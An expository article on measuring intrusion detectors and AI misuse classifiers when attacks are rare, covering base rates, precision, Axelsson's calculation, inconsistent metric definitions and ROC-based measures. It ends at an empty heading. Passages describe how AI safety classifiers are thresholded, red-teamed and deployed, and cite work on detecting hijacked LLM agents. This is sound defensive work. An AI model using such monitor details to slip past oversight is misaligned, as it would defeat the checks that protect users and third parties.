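# Evaluating intrusion and misuse classifiers when attacks are rare and analysts' time is limited

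## What a detector does and how its errors are counted

Intrusion detection means monitoring the events in a computer system or network for signs that someone is attacking it or breaking its rules of use. A busy network produces far more events than people can read, so organisations have software check them first. Some of this software examines network traffic, and some examines log entries, running programs and file changes on a single machine. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), a handbook for US federal agencies, lists causes of the incidents this software has to find, which include worms and spyware, outsiders who get in from the internet, and authorised users who abuse their privileges.

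Companies that run large AI models now put similar software on their own traffic. Here the concern is a customer who uses the model itself to do harm, for example to attack someone else's computers or to develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by the company that makes the Claude models, describes its misuse classifiers as smaller AI systems that run during a conversation and detect requests for potentially harmful work, or potentially harmful answers. (Older security writing also has the term "misuse detection", which means something narrower: matching events against known attacks.)

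### From item to alert

Intrusion detectors and AI misuse classifiers both compute a score for how suspicious an item is and raise an alert if the score passes a threshold.

The item a detector scores can be a packet, a log record, a message, a session (everything one user does in one sitting) or the whole history of an account. The choice affects what the detector can find. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, all at Anthropic) compared a system that scored a user's prompt and the model's reply separately with one that scored the reply together with its prompt. Testers trying to defeat the safeguards found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against separate scoring, and 2 in 226,000 against joint scoring. The rate for joint scoring was roughly half that for separate scoring, though two vulnerabilities are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

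A score can be a simple count, such as the number of failed connection attempts in 60 seconds. It can also be more elaborate. One of the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built takes numbers that the language model has already computed internally while writing its answer, multiplies them by learned weights, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, representing the probability that the exchange is harmful. Other detectors only report a match or no match, which amounts to a score with two possible values.

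Signature detection compares each item with patterns taken from known attacks, such as the filename of a known piece of malware, so it finds little beyond what someone has already described. Anomaly detection builds a profile of normal activity and flags whatever departs from it, so it can catch new attacks but also flags harmless oddities, like a large file transfer that maintenance staff run once a month. The Anthropic classifiers fit neither description very well. Their developers train them on synthetic examples, guided by written rules about which content is harmful, and hope that they generalise to requests the examples don't cover.

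People can set a threshold with different aims. Cunningham and colleagues chose one threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with chatbots. For another classifier, which only selected exchanges for closer examination, they set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks their own testers had produced.

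Lowering a detector's threshold makes it catch more attacks but also flag more harmless items, and raising it does the opposite. Scarfone and Mell observe that many organisations accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks, although this requires extra analysis. Anthropic made the same choice for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. It set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were likely benign, and called this a "safety margin".

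Adjusting the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once. That requires a detector that is better at telling attacks from harmless items. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports a change that was at least partly an improvement of this kind. The company rewrote the rules that define restricted biology content and retrained the classifier on new data. In its own tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic adds that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content (work that could serve either good or bad ends), but does not say how often. An outsider therefore cannot tell how much of the 85% came from better discrimination and how much from a more permissive boundary.

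### What follows an alert

The operator of a detector decides what an alert sets off. The simplest option is only to log it. Scarfone and Mell explain that some intrusion sensors have a simulation mode for this purpose. The sensor records when it would have blocked something, so administrators can correct its settings before they let it block anything. Cunningham and colleagues similarly ran their final system in "shadow deployment", on real customer traffic but without acting on the results. With logging alone, a false alarm does almost no harm until someone has to spend time reading it, if anyone ever does, but real attacks also go ahead unhindered.

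More often an alert goes to a person. In a large organisation that person usually works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives and investigates alerts, and a false alarm takes up their time. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, states that a false alarm "wastes analyst time but causes no direct security harm". This is fair for a single alert but harder to accept for thousands, because an analyst who is busy with a false alarm is not looking at a real one.

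The detector can also act by itself. An intrusion prevention system may cut a connection or block a user account or an internet address, and an AI company's classifier may stop the model from answering. A mistake then affects the person who was flagged. Anthropic's customer help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes these effects in some detail. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request, the service by default hands it to a less capable model, tells the user, and stays with that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model takes in, so text the user never typed can trigger them. In some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for a request that its classifier stops before the model has produced any output. It says it does this to disrupt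 coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories.

A detector can also pass the item to a slower and more accurate detector. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a classifier that needed little computation screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to one that needed more. Nearly all of that 10% was presumably harmless, but the first classifier could flag so much because a false alarm at this stage used only some extra computation and no user noticed it.

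### A million sessions

In an invented example, a service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless sessions. Each session falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is an attack and whether the detector flags it.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
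| Harmless | 9,999 false positives | 989,901 true negatives | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 alerts | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

"Positive" means that the detector raised an alert, and "true" means that its decision to alert or not was correct. A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is an attack that triggered no alert.

This table gives four proportions. *Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of all sessions that are attacks (100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%). The *true-positive rate*, often called recall or the detection rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags (90 in 100, or 90%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless sessions that the detector flags (9,999 in 999,900, or 1%). *Precision* is the share of alerts that are real attacks (90 in 10,089, or about 0.9%).

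If one session in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of harmless sessions alone produces about 111 false alarms for every real one. Harmless sessions so outnumber attacks that false alarms on just 1% of them far exceed the attacks caught. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this the central problem of the field.

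Precision in practice can be even lower than in the example. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. That precision is about one-ninetieth of the invented detector's. The figure happens to equal the prevalence in the example, but it is a share of alerts, not sessions. Because the measurement comes from a single centre, it does not show how common such low precision is.

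These counts assume that people agree on which sessions are attacks, and with AI misuse they may not. Anthropic's post on biology defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content that is out of scope, and its scope includes dual-use research in areas like virology and toxicology. Under that definition, blocking a vaccine researcher's virology question is not a false positive, because the classifier did what its rules require. If "attack" means that somebody intends harm, the same block is a false positive. The two definitions therefore give different false-positive rates, possibly very different ones, for the same classifier and traffic. Network security has a milder version of this problem. Scarfone and Mell mention the person who mistypes an address and accidentally tries to connect to a machine they have no permission to use.

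### When "false-positive rate" means something else

People often say "false-positive rate" when they mean the share of alerts that are false. In the example, the 9,999 false alerts are 1% of all harmless sessions, which is the false-positive rate, and 99.1% of all alerts. A vendor who advertises the 1% and an analyst who complains about the 99% can therefore both be describing the same detector correctly.

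"False alarm rate" is worse. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected definitions of it from published work on intrusion detection and found that they contradict one another. Applied to the invented detector, they give these results:

| What various authors call the "false alarm rate" | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of harmless items that the detector flags | 1% |
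| Share of alerts that are false | 99.1% |
| Share of attacks that the detector misses | 10% |
| Average of the false-positive rate and the share of attacks missed | 5.5% |
| Sum of the false-positive rate and the share of attacks missed | 11% |

Erbacher reasonably objects that a missed attack raises no alarm and so cannot be a false one. He suspects that some of these formulas began as typing errors that later authors copied. "Detection rate" is also defined inconsistently. Most authors use it for the true-positive rate, but he found one paper that used it for precision, which in the example would change the figure from 90% to 0.9%. He also describes a survey that listed detection rates from three papers side by side without mentioning that each paper had used a different formula.

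Even careful writers sometimes confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. Axelsson defines the false alarm rate as the probability of an alarm when there is no intrusion, which is the 1% in the example. In the same article he writes of "a 50% false alarm rate" among 100 alarms, where he can only mean that half of the alarms are false. More recently, *SIR-Bench* scores an agent on the share of benign alerts that it correctly dismisses and labels this a "precision proxy". The invented detector correctly ignores 99% of harmless sessions, but its precision is 0.9%. The share of benign cases correctly dismissed can stand in for precision only where attacks make up a good part of what the system examines.

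Even with the right formula, the result depends on which items are counted. Once a detector has raised its 10,089 alerts, a person or a second program has to sort them, and researchers use the same terms to measure that step. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of language models that sort alerts, defines recall as the fraction of attack alerts that reach an analyst. In the example, a sorting program with 90% recall would pass on 81 of the 90 attack alerts, so 81 of the day's 100 attacks would reach an analyst. The 10 attacks that the detector missed never became alerts, so they do not lower the program's recall. Ndichu and colleagues likewise compute their false-positive rate over alerts, using the labels that analysts assign, so it measures the analysts' mistakes rather than the detector's.

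Reports, especially those on AI systems, often give the flag rate instead of the false-positive rate. The flag rate is the share of all items that the detector flags. In the example it is 10,089 in 1,000,000, or 1.01%, which is almost the same as the false-positive rate because nearly all sessions are harmless. Operators like the flag rate because they can measure it on their own traffic without knowing which items were attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system on real traffic. At that rate, a million exchanges would produce 500 alerts, but operators can't tell from the flag rate alone how many of those are real attacks.

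## How the rarity of attacks determines how many alerts are real

In the million-session example, the precision of 0.9% came from counting alerts. An operator can also calculate it from the prevalence and the detector's true- and false-positive rates. This is useful because developers usually measure those rates in a test, where attacks are far more common than in real traffic.

### Bayes' theorem and the odds form

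A test measures how often the detector raises an alert when there is an attack. An analyst who has an alert on the screen needs the reverse, the probability that there is an attack given the alert. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(attack given alert) = P(attack) × P(alert given attack) / P(alert)

P(attack) is the prevalence, or π for short. An alert comes either from an attack that the detector catches or from a harmless item that it flags by mistake, so P(alert) is the sum of the probabilities of these two events. With TPR and FPR for the true- and false-positive rates, the theorem becomes:

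precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The same relation is easier to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a precision of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Dividing precision by one minus precision cancels the long denominator and leaves:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds that an item is an attack before the detector's output is known. The second, the ratio of the rates, is the number by which an alert multiplies those odds. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the ratio is 90. An alert is therefore strong evidence, but it raises the odds only to about 1 to 111, which agrees with the count of alerts.

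Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, prove the equivalent result that, at a given prevalence, two detector settings have the same precision exactly when they have the same ratio of false-positive rate to true-positive rate. Halving the false-positive rate therefore raises precision as much as doubling the true-positive rate. Most of the possible gain in precision comes from lowering the false-positive rate, because a detector that already catches 70% of attacks can improve its true-positive rate by a factor of at most 1.43, while its false-positive rate could in principle fall a thousandfold. They also point out that precision is highest when the false-positive rate goes to zero, even if the true-positive rate goes to zero with it, so precision should not be the only basis for choosing a detector.

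A proportional fall in the false-positive rate can offset a fall in prevalence. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks. If 1% of interactions are attacks and the false-positive rate is 1%, its precision is 47.6%. If both rates are ten times lower, its precision is 47.4%.

Someone who wants a certain precision, say q, can solve the odds equation for the highest false-positive rate that still achieves it:

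highest FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π) × (1 − q) / q

If the operator of the invented service wants half of the alerts to be real, the last factor is 1 and the highest acceptable false-positive rate is about 0.009%. The detector's actual rate of 1% is about 111 times that. When attacks are rare, π / (1 − π) is almost the same as π, so as a rule of thumb, the false-positive rate can be no higher than the prevalence times the detection rate if half of the alerts are to be real.

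### Axelsson's calculation

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this reasoning to an imaginary computer installation. Axelsson's longer 2000 article uses the same numbers and adds a comparison with test results.

The installation has a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Together they produce about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries, each for one action on a computer) a day. Axelsson assumed one or two intrusion attempts a day and used two in his calculation. He estimated that each attempt affects ten records, based on an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in logs. That makes 20 attack records in 1,000,000, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to the alarms.

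Axelsson then asked how low the false-positive rate would have to be. At 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of about 66%. (The 1999 paper misprints this as "0.66%".) Lowering the detection rate to a more realistic 70% reduces precision only to about 58%.

To turn these rates into a number of alarms, Axelsson grouped each day's records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each. Two of these events are intrusions. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 then means one false alarm a day. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would meet a seemingly reasonable limit of 100 false alarms a day, but even a detector that caught both intrusions would then raise 102 alarms, of which only two were real, a precision of about 2%. Axelsson expected that at that precision nobody would care when the alarm went off.

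He also calculated the probability that there is no intrusion when the detector raises no alarm. It is close to 100% for any detector with a low false-positive rate, however few intrusions it catches, mainly because 99.998% of events are harmless. A detector that never raised an alarm would also be right 99.998% of the time.

### The comparison with tested detectors

In 1999 Axelsson doubted that even signature detection, which people often considered the least prone to false alarms, could achieve a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions. For the 2000 article he collected results from three sets of tests and compared them with his requirement of 70% detection at that false-positive rate.

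The largest test was the 1998 evaluation that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US military research agency. The laboratory simulated the network of an air force base, inserted attacks, and had several research groups run their detectors on the recordings. Axelsson plotted three of the better systems. The best came close to his requirement, while the other two had false-positive rates at least ten times higher.

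Warrender and colleagues had tested detectors on system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Most of these calls were recorded on machines in normal use. Two of their methods also came close. One learned rules from examples, and the other was a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of which calls tend to follow which.

The third source was a 1993 study by Helman and Liepins, which tested two anomaly detectors. Both had false-positive rates at least ten times Axelsson's limit. Across the three sources, Axelsson found several systems with rates between ten and a thousand times his limit. In his installation, about 15% of a system's alarms would have been real at ten times the limit, and about 0.15% at a thousand times.

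From this he concluded that anomaly detection might still need much improvement, and that the picture for signature detection was less clear. The first conclusion rests on only one study, by Helman and Liepins, because he counted no others as tests of anomaly detection. The Warrender detectors, which did much better, had learned partly from normal behaviour, so counting them as anomaly detectors would have made anomaly detection look better.

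Axelsson acknowledged several weaknesses in the comparison. Some points on his graphs were his own interpretations of published results, and where a study gave a range, he used the most favorable value. He had to rescale the DARPA results to his own number of events. US export restrictions kept him from examining the DARPA data, and the published report withheld the names of the systems. He suspected but could not check that the harmless traffic had hardly changed between the training data and the test data, which would have made false alarms look rarer than they would be on a new network. He concluded that proving detectors cannot meet the standard would take as much work as showing that they can.

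### The assumed prevalence and tolerance

Axelsson called his probabilities subjective and wrote that figures for real intrusion attempts were hard to get. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) put the DARPA evaluation at 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, or 6.5 in 100,000, about three times Axelsson's figure. They describe the 660,000 sessions as one day's traffic, whereas Axelsson gives 66,000 events a day for the same evaluation, so one of the two papers may have the period wrong. In any case, Lincoln Laboratory decided how many attacks to insert, so the rate reflects the test design and provides very little evidence of how often attacks happen.

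The prevalence can also change after an operator has installed the detector. Cárdenas and colleagues note that intruders partly control it by deciding how often to attack. The researchers therefore calculate precision over a range of prevalences, plotting values from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100. *Evaluating Deception* also recommends using a range, because operators rarely know the prevalence precisely.

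Axelsson also made an assumption about how many false alarms analysts would tolerate. He knew of no experiments with security staff, so he relied on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that people stop trusting an alarm even before half of its warnings are false. He therefore thought it generous to the detector to assume that analysts would tolerate half of its alarms being false.

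A lower target allows a much higher false-positive rate. If the security officer accepts nine false alarms for each real one, the factor (1 − q) / q rises from 1 to 9, and at 70% detection the false-positive rate can be as high as 12.6 in 100,000. That would produce about 14 alarms a day, which one person could probably check. Axelsson conceded that when alarms are few the officer could in theory investigate them all, but he worried that the officer would learn to ignore them. The requirement of 1 in 100,000 therefore depends on a guess about human behaviour as well as on Bayes' theorem.

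Others have accepted far more false alarms. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse legitimate system commands. The detector produced many more false positives than its developers had expected, which they later traced to the base rate. They still preferred to have analysts sift through the false alarms rather than reduce them and risk missing real attacks.

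Ulvila and Gaffney use costs to determine how many false alarms are tolerable. They assume that ignoring an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm, and they model a detector on one from the DARPA evaluation. If intrusions are as common as in that evaluation, the detector's best setting catches 72% of them, with a false-positive rate of 15 in 100,000. Only about 24% of its alarms would be real, but responding to them would still be worthwhile.

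### What counts as one item

Axelsson grouped attack records and harmless records alike in tens, so moving from records to events left the prevalence unchanged but reduced the workload. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that judges each record separately produces ten false alarms a day, while one that judges events produces one. For a detector that catches every attack, precision is about two-thirds either way, but with separate records the officer gets 20 real alerts, all from the same two intrusions, plus ten unrelated false alarms.

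Grouping the records differently also changes the prevalence. Suppose that the 1,000,000 records form 10,000 sessions of 100 records each and that each intrusion stays within one session. The prevalence is now 2 in 10,000, ten times higher than before, and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 is enough for 66% of alerts to be real. That rate still allows only one false alarm a day. A detector gains nothing from the grouping if it judges each record separately and flags a session when any record looks suspicious, because it has about 100 chances per session to raise a false alarm. To benefit, it has to use the other records in the session to judge more accurately.

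Comparing the number of false alarms with the number of attacks caught avoids much of this confusion, and Axelsson recommends it in his conclusion. He admits that he "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records, and thinks that different detectors and different kinds of intrusion would need different units.

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a critique of the DARPA evaluation, McHugh (2000) argues that no single unit suits every detector, because the right unit is the information the detector used to reach its decision. That unit is the packet for a detector that looks for patterns in individual packets, and the session for one that follows an exchange between two machines from start to finish. Lincoln Laboratory scored every system by session, and McHugh thought this would bias the results of systems that decide on some other basis. He also asked whether the evaluators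 had counted sessions of kinds that could never contain an attack. Counting them would lower the reported false-positive rate without changing the number of false alarms.

*A Cross-Domain Comparable Measurement Framework to Quantify Intrusion Detection Effectiveness* treats the choice of unit and the base-rate fallacy as the two key obstacles to comparing detectors. It proposes counting "signals", meaning signs of an event that a particular detector can observe.

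The choice of unit also explains much of the alarming result Erbacher reached in 2022, when he re-examined Axelsson's argument with figures for a much larger network. He started from a published 2011 measurement of 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day, which is about 120 million packets an hour at an average of 871 bytes per packet. He assumed that a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of these packets, a rate he thought typical of current research and perhaps optimistic. That makes about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handles 12 alerts an hour, the organisation would need some 37,000 analysts on duty at any time, and about 148,000 to cover four shifts.

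This calculation estimates workload without using the prevalence of attacks, and it assumes that an analyst examines every flagged packet separately. Erbacher acknowledges that session data are less problematic and that software could remove duplicate alerts, though he found no research showing how much this would help. If the detector judged sessions of 100 packets with the same error rate, there would be about 4,400 false alarms an hour, enough work for 370 analysts per shift. That is one-hundredth of his figure, but still more analysts than most organisations could employ.

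Erbacher compares his result with a survey by the security company FireEye, in which 37% of security executives at large firms reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. He uses the gap between 14 and 443,000 to measure how far research detectors are from being usable. The executives also said that 52% of the alerts were false. If they were right, the alerts had a precision of 48%, close to the level Axelsson wanted. Either the products they used made far fewer errors than the detectors in research papers, or something removed most of the false alarms before anyone counted them.

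Erbacher estimated that false-positive rates had improved at most about tenfold since Axelsson's article, while the volume of data had grown by much more. He complained that researchers had forgotten the article. Base-rate neglect is nonetheless a well-known mistake, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists it among ten common pitfalls that Arp and colleagues documented in machine learning for security.

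### Whether the rates carry over from test to deployment

The formula lets a developer measure a detector on a test set with many attacks and then calculate its precision for traffic where attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to detectors of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. The paper states that the method assumes the score distributions for attacks and for harmless items each stay the same when prevalence changes. Under that assumption, any given threshold keeps the same true- and false-positive rates.

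*PhreshPhish* (2025), which introduces a collection of phishing websites, gives the same formula with the caveat that it holds for a fixed, trained model. A fixed model is necessary but not sufficient, because its detection and false-positive rates can change as well as the prevalence. This happens in practice when a new network has harmless traffic that looks more like an attack, or when attackers change their methods. In the DARPA evaluation, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. Cárdenas and colleagues add that an intruder can deliberately raise the false-positive rate by crafting harmless packets that set off alarms.

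Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, were able to check the formula against real data, although their detector had nothing to do with security. It looked for sudden movements in the price of stock-index futures, which were supposed to mark official economic announcements. Because the announcement times are public, the researchers could tell which detections were real. They ran the same detector on three pools of candidate times:

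| Pool of candidate times | Number of candidates | Prevalence | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled meetings of the US central bank | 140 | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (employment figures) | 200 | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month (inflation figures) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 18.3% |

If precision had carried over from the first two pools, it would have been about 95.5% in the third. The formula predicted 17.7%, and the measured precision was 18.3%. The first pool is a particularly poor test of a detector because it contains no harmless items, so even a detector that flagged everything would have 100% precision.

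The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang and colleagues put the third pool's own true-positive rate into the formula. An operator about to deploy a detector does not have that number. Their counts imply that the detector found about 90% of the real events in the first pool but only about 66% to 68% in the other two. With the first pool's rate, the formula would have predicted a precision of about 23%, which is well above 18.3% but much closer to it than 95.5% is.

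A scaling error in the detector's code gave it a theoretical false-positive rate of 36.1% on random price movements, and the rate in the third pool was about 35%. In a simulation where 2% of the candidates were real events, the faulty detector had a precision of 5.3%, compared with 88.2% for one with the correct scaling.

The study confirms the arithmetic and is one of the few to measure how wrong people can be when they assume that precision measured in one setting holds in another. It can't show whether an intrusion detector's rates stay constant, because prices, unlike attacks, aren't designed to evade detection. Its lowest prevalence was also about 5,000 times Axelsson's. *Evaluating Deception* recommends that operators estimate the false-positive rate on their own harmless traffic or adjust the rate to match that traffic. Nearly all of their traffic is harmless, so this is usually easier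 than checking the detection rate.

### If attacks are ten times more or less common

Nobody knows the prevalence of attacks well, so conclusions are useful only if they hold over a wide range of values. The figures below assume a detector that catches 70% of attacks, and the middle column uses Axelsson's prevalence.

| | 2 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest false-positive rate for 50% precision | 1.4 in 1,000,000 | 1.4 in 100,000 | 1.4 in 10,000 |
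| Precision at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 | 12% | 58% | 93% |
| Precision at 1 in 10,000 | 1.4% | 12% | 58% |
| Precision at 1 in 1,000 | 0.14% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Precision at 0.37%, Erbacher's figure | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.6% |

Axelsson's limit of 1 in 100,000 on the false-positive rate applies only to the attack rate he assumed. If attacks are ten times more common, a detector with ten times that false-positive rate is good enough, and some of the systems he judged inadequate might have passed. If attacks are ten times rarer, even the best systems in his comparison fail, with about seven false alarms for each real one.

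His conclusion about detectors with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 or more still holds. Most of their alerts are false in every column, and would be under any plausible correction to his estimate of prevalence. At a false-positive rate of 1%, attacks would have to make up about 1.4% of all events for half of the alerts to be real. In his small installation, that would mean about 1,400 attacks a day.

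An operator can also raise the prevalence of attacks among examined items by checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of activity, as *Evaluating Deception* suggests. If attacks are ten times more common there, the odds that an alert is real also rise tenfold, provided that the detector's rates stay the same. Those rates may change, because harmless activity at those points can look more like an attack than ordinary traffic does. Attacks elsewhere also go unexamined.

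## Which performance measures remain informative when attacks are rare

Papers often report a detector's performance as one number, such as accuracy or F1 score. In *SoK*, Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) reviewed 609 papers on intrusion detection in industrial plants and found that the most frequently used measures are ambiguous. When attacks are rare, a single number can mislead because it changes with prevalence, so a result from a test with many attacks doesn't hold in deployment. It can also mislead by averaging over thresholds that would produce far more alerts than anyone could review.

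### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of all items that a detector judges correctly. With TP, TN, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, the formula is:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Accuracy can rank a detector that catches no attacks above one that catches most of them. In the million-session example, a detector that never raises an alert is 99.99% accurate, while the one that catches 90 of the attacks is 99.0% accurate because of its false alarms.

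Accuracy is a weighted average of the detector's success rates on attacks and on harmless items, so it changes with prevalence unless the two rates are equal. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), a study written for biologists, gives a small example in which they are equal. The classifier correctly classified 60% of the positive items and 60% of the negative ones. When the share of positives fell from a half to a quarter, accuracy stayed at 60% while precision fell from 60% to 33%. Accuracy is a reasonable basis for choosing a detector only if attacks and harmless items are about equally common and both kinds of error do similar harm.

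The F1 score combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 formula doesn't include true negatives, so a detector that never alerts has an F1 of 0 even when almost all items are harmless. But F1 depends heavily on prevalence. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.92 on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless items. If 0.1% of items are attacks, the same detector has an F1 of 0.035, entirely because its precision falls from 95% to 1.8%. A reader who has only the F1 score can't recalculate it for another prevalence, because that requires the true- and false-positive rates.

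The second form of the formula also shows that F1 gives equal weight to a false alarm and a missed attack. Ulvila and Gaffney, by contrast, assumed that a missed intrusion is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. Variants such as F2, which gives recall more weight, change this balance, but someone still has to choose the weight. If equal weighting suits an operator, F1 can help them compare detectors on the same realistic traffic.

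### ROC curves and AUROC

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every operating point. Random guessing gives a diagonal line. The curve doesn't depend on prevalence, because the true-positive rate covers only attacks and the false-positive rate covers only harmless items.

AUROC, the area under this curve, is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless item. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write it in a form that is easier to connect to alerts:

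AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t), where t takes the score of each attack in turn

FPR(t) is the share of harmless items that score above t. Even an AUROC of 0.99 means that, on average, 1% of harmless items score higher than an attack. In the example service, an analyst working down from the highest score would read about 10,000 harmless sessions, on average, before reaching a given attack.

AUROC also gives equal weight to all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, although an operator may only be able to use a tiny part of that range. Two invented detectors show how much this can matter. The *narrow* detector recognises one family of attacks, which makes up 60% of the total. It ranks these attacks at the top, mixed evenly with the highest-scoring 1 in 10,000 of harmless sessions, and it can't distinguish the other 40% from ordinary traffic. The *broad* detector gives somewhat higher scores to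 attacks of every kind. Its scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless sessions and one for attacks, with centres 2.33 standard deviations apart. The narrow detector's AUROC is 0.80 and the broad detector's is 0.95. With 100 attacks in a million sessions, they give these results:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Attacks the narrow detector catches | Attacks the broad detector catches |
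|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 22 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 in 10 | 99,990 | 64 | 85 |

The ROC curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 2%, so the broad detector, which has the higher AUROC, is better only for operators who can review at least 20,000 false alarms a day. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the narrow detector catches more than seven times as many attacks.

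Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated a similar pair of classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8. The score distributions they used imply that at a false-positive rate of 1%, one classifier finds about 32% of the positives and the other about 4%.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody yet knows where they will be used or what their errors will cost. Without that knowledge, it makes sense not to favour any part of the score range. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of an attack. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a tutorial built on constructed cases, describes three sets of predicted probabilities that all have an AUROC of 0.825, although some are much too extreme and others much too cautious.

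### Measuring only low false-positive rates

Partial AUROC restricts the area to false-positive rates up to some limit a:

partial AUROC = (area under the ROC curve from FPR = 0 to FPR = a) / a

Dividing the area under the ROC curve up to a false-positive rate of a by a gives the average recall over that range. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the average is about 0.57 for the narrow detector and about 0.16 for the broad one. Like AUROC, this measure doesn't depend on prevalence. It suits an operator who knows roughly how many false alarms analysts can handle but hasn't yet set a threshold.

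Saito and Rehmsmeier discuss two methods related to partial AUROC. ROC50 counts the true positives a classifier finds before its 50th false positive. This result depends on the size of the test, since 50 false positives are 5% of 1,000 harmless items but only 0.005% of a million. The concentrated ROC plot stretches the left end of the horizontal axis. With the stretching they describe, false-positive rates up to 50% fill 97% of the axis, but rates up to 1 in 10,000 still get only 0.07% of it, which is too little to see.

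A logarithmic axis solves this problem by giving each tenfold change in the false-positive rate the same width. Carlini and colleagues (2022) recommended plotting ROC curves with both axes logarithmic and reporting the true-positive rate at false-positive rates below 0.1%. Their paper, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, studies attacks that try to find out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. Earlier researchers had often judged these attacks by their average success, but Carlini and colleagues showed that an attack could look strong on average and still fail to identify anyone with confidence. An attack that exposes a few people with near certainty is a serious breach of privacy, even if it does no better than guessing for everyone else.

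A privacy attacker needs a low false-positive rate to be sure about individuals. The argument also applies to intrusion detection, where a security team needs a low rate to keep the number of alerts manageable.

The recommended number is recall at a fixed false-positive rate:

recall at FPR a = the highest TPR of any threshold whose FPR is at most a

Recall at a given false-alarm rate a doesn't depend on prevalence, but the choice of a should. An operator can set a by dividing the number of false alarms that staff can review by the number of harmless items. If staff at the example service can review 100 false alarms a day, the operator would compare detectors at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Recall reported only at a rate of 1% is of little use to this operator. Very low rates are harder to measure, though, because the test must include a great many harmless items.

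### An experiment on reasoning and recall

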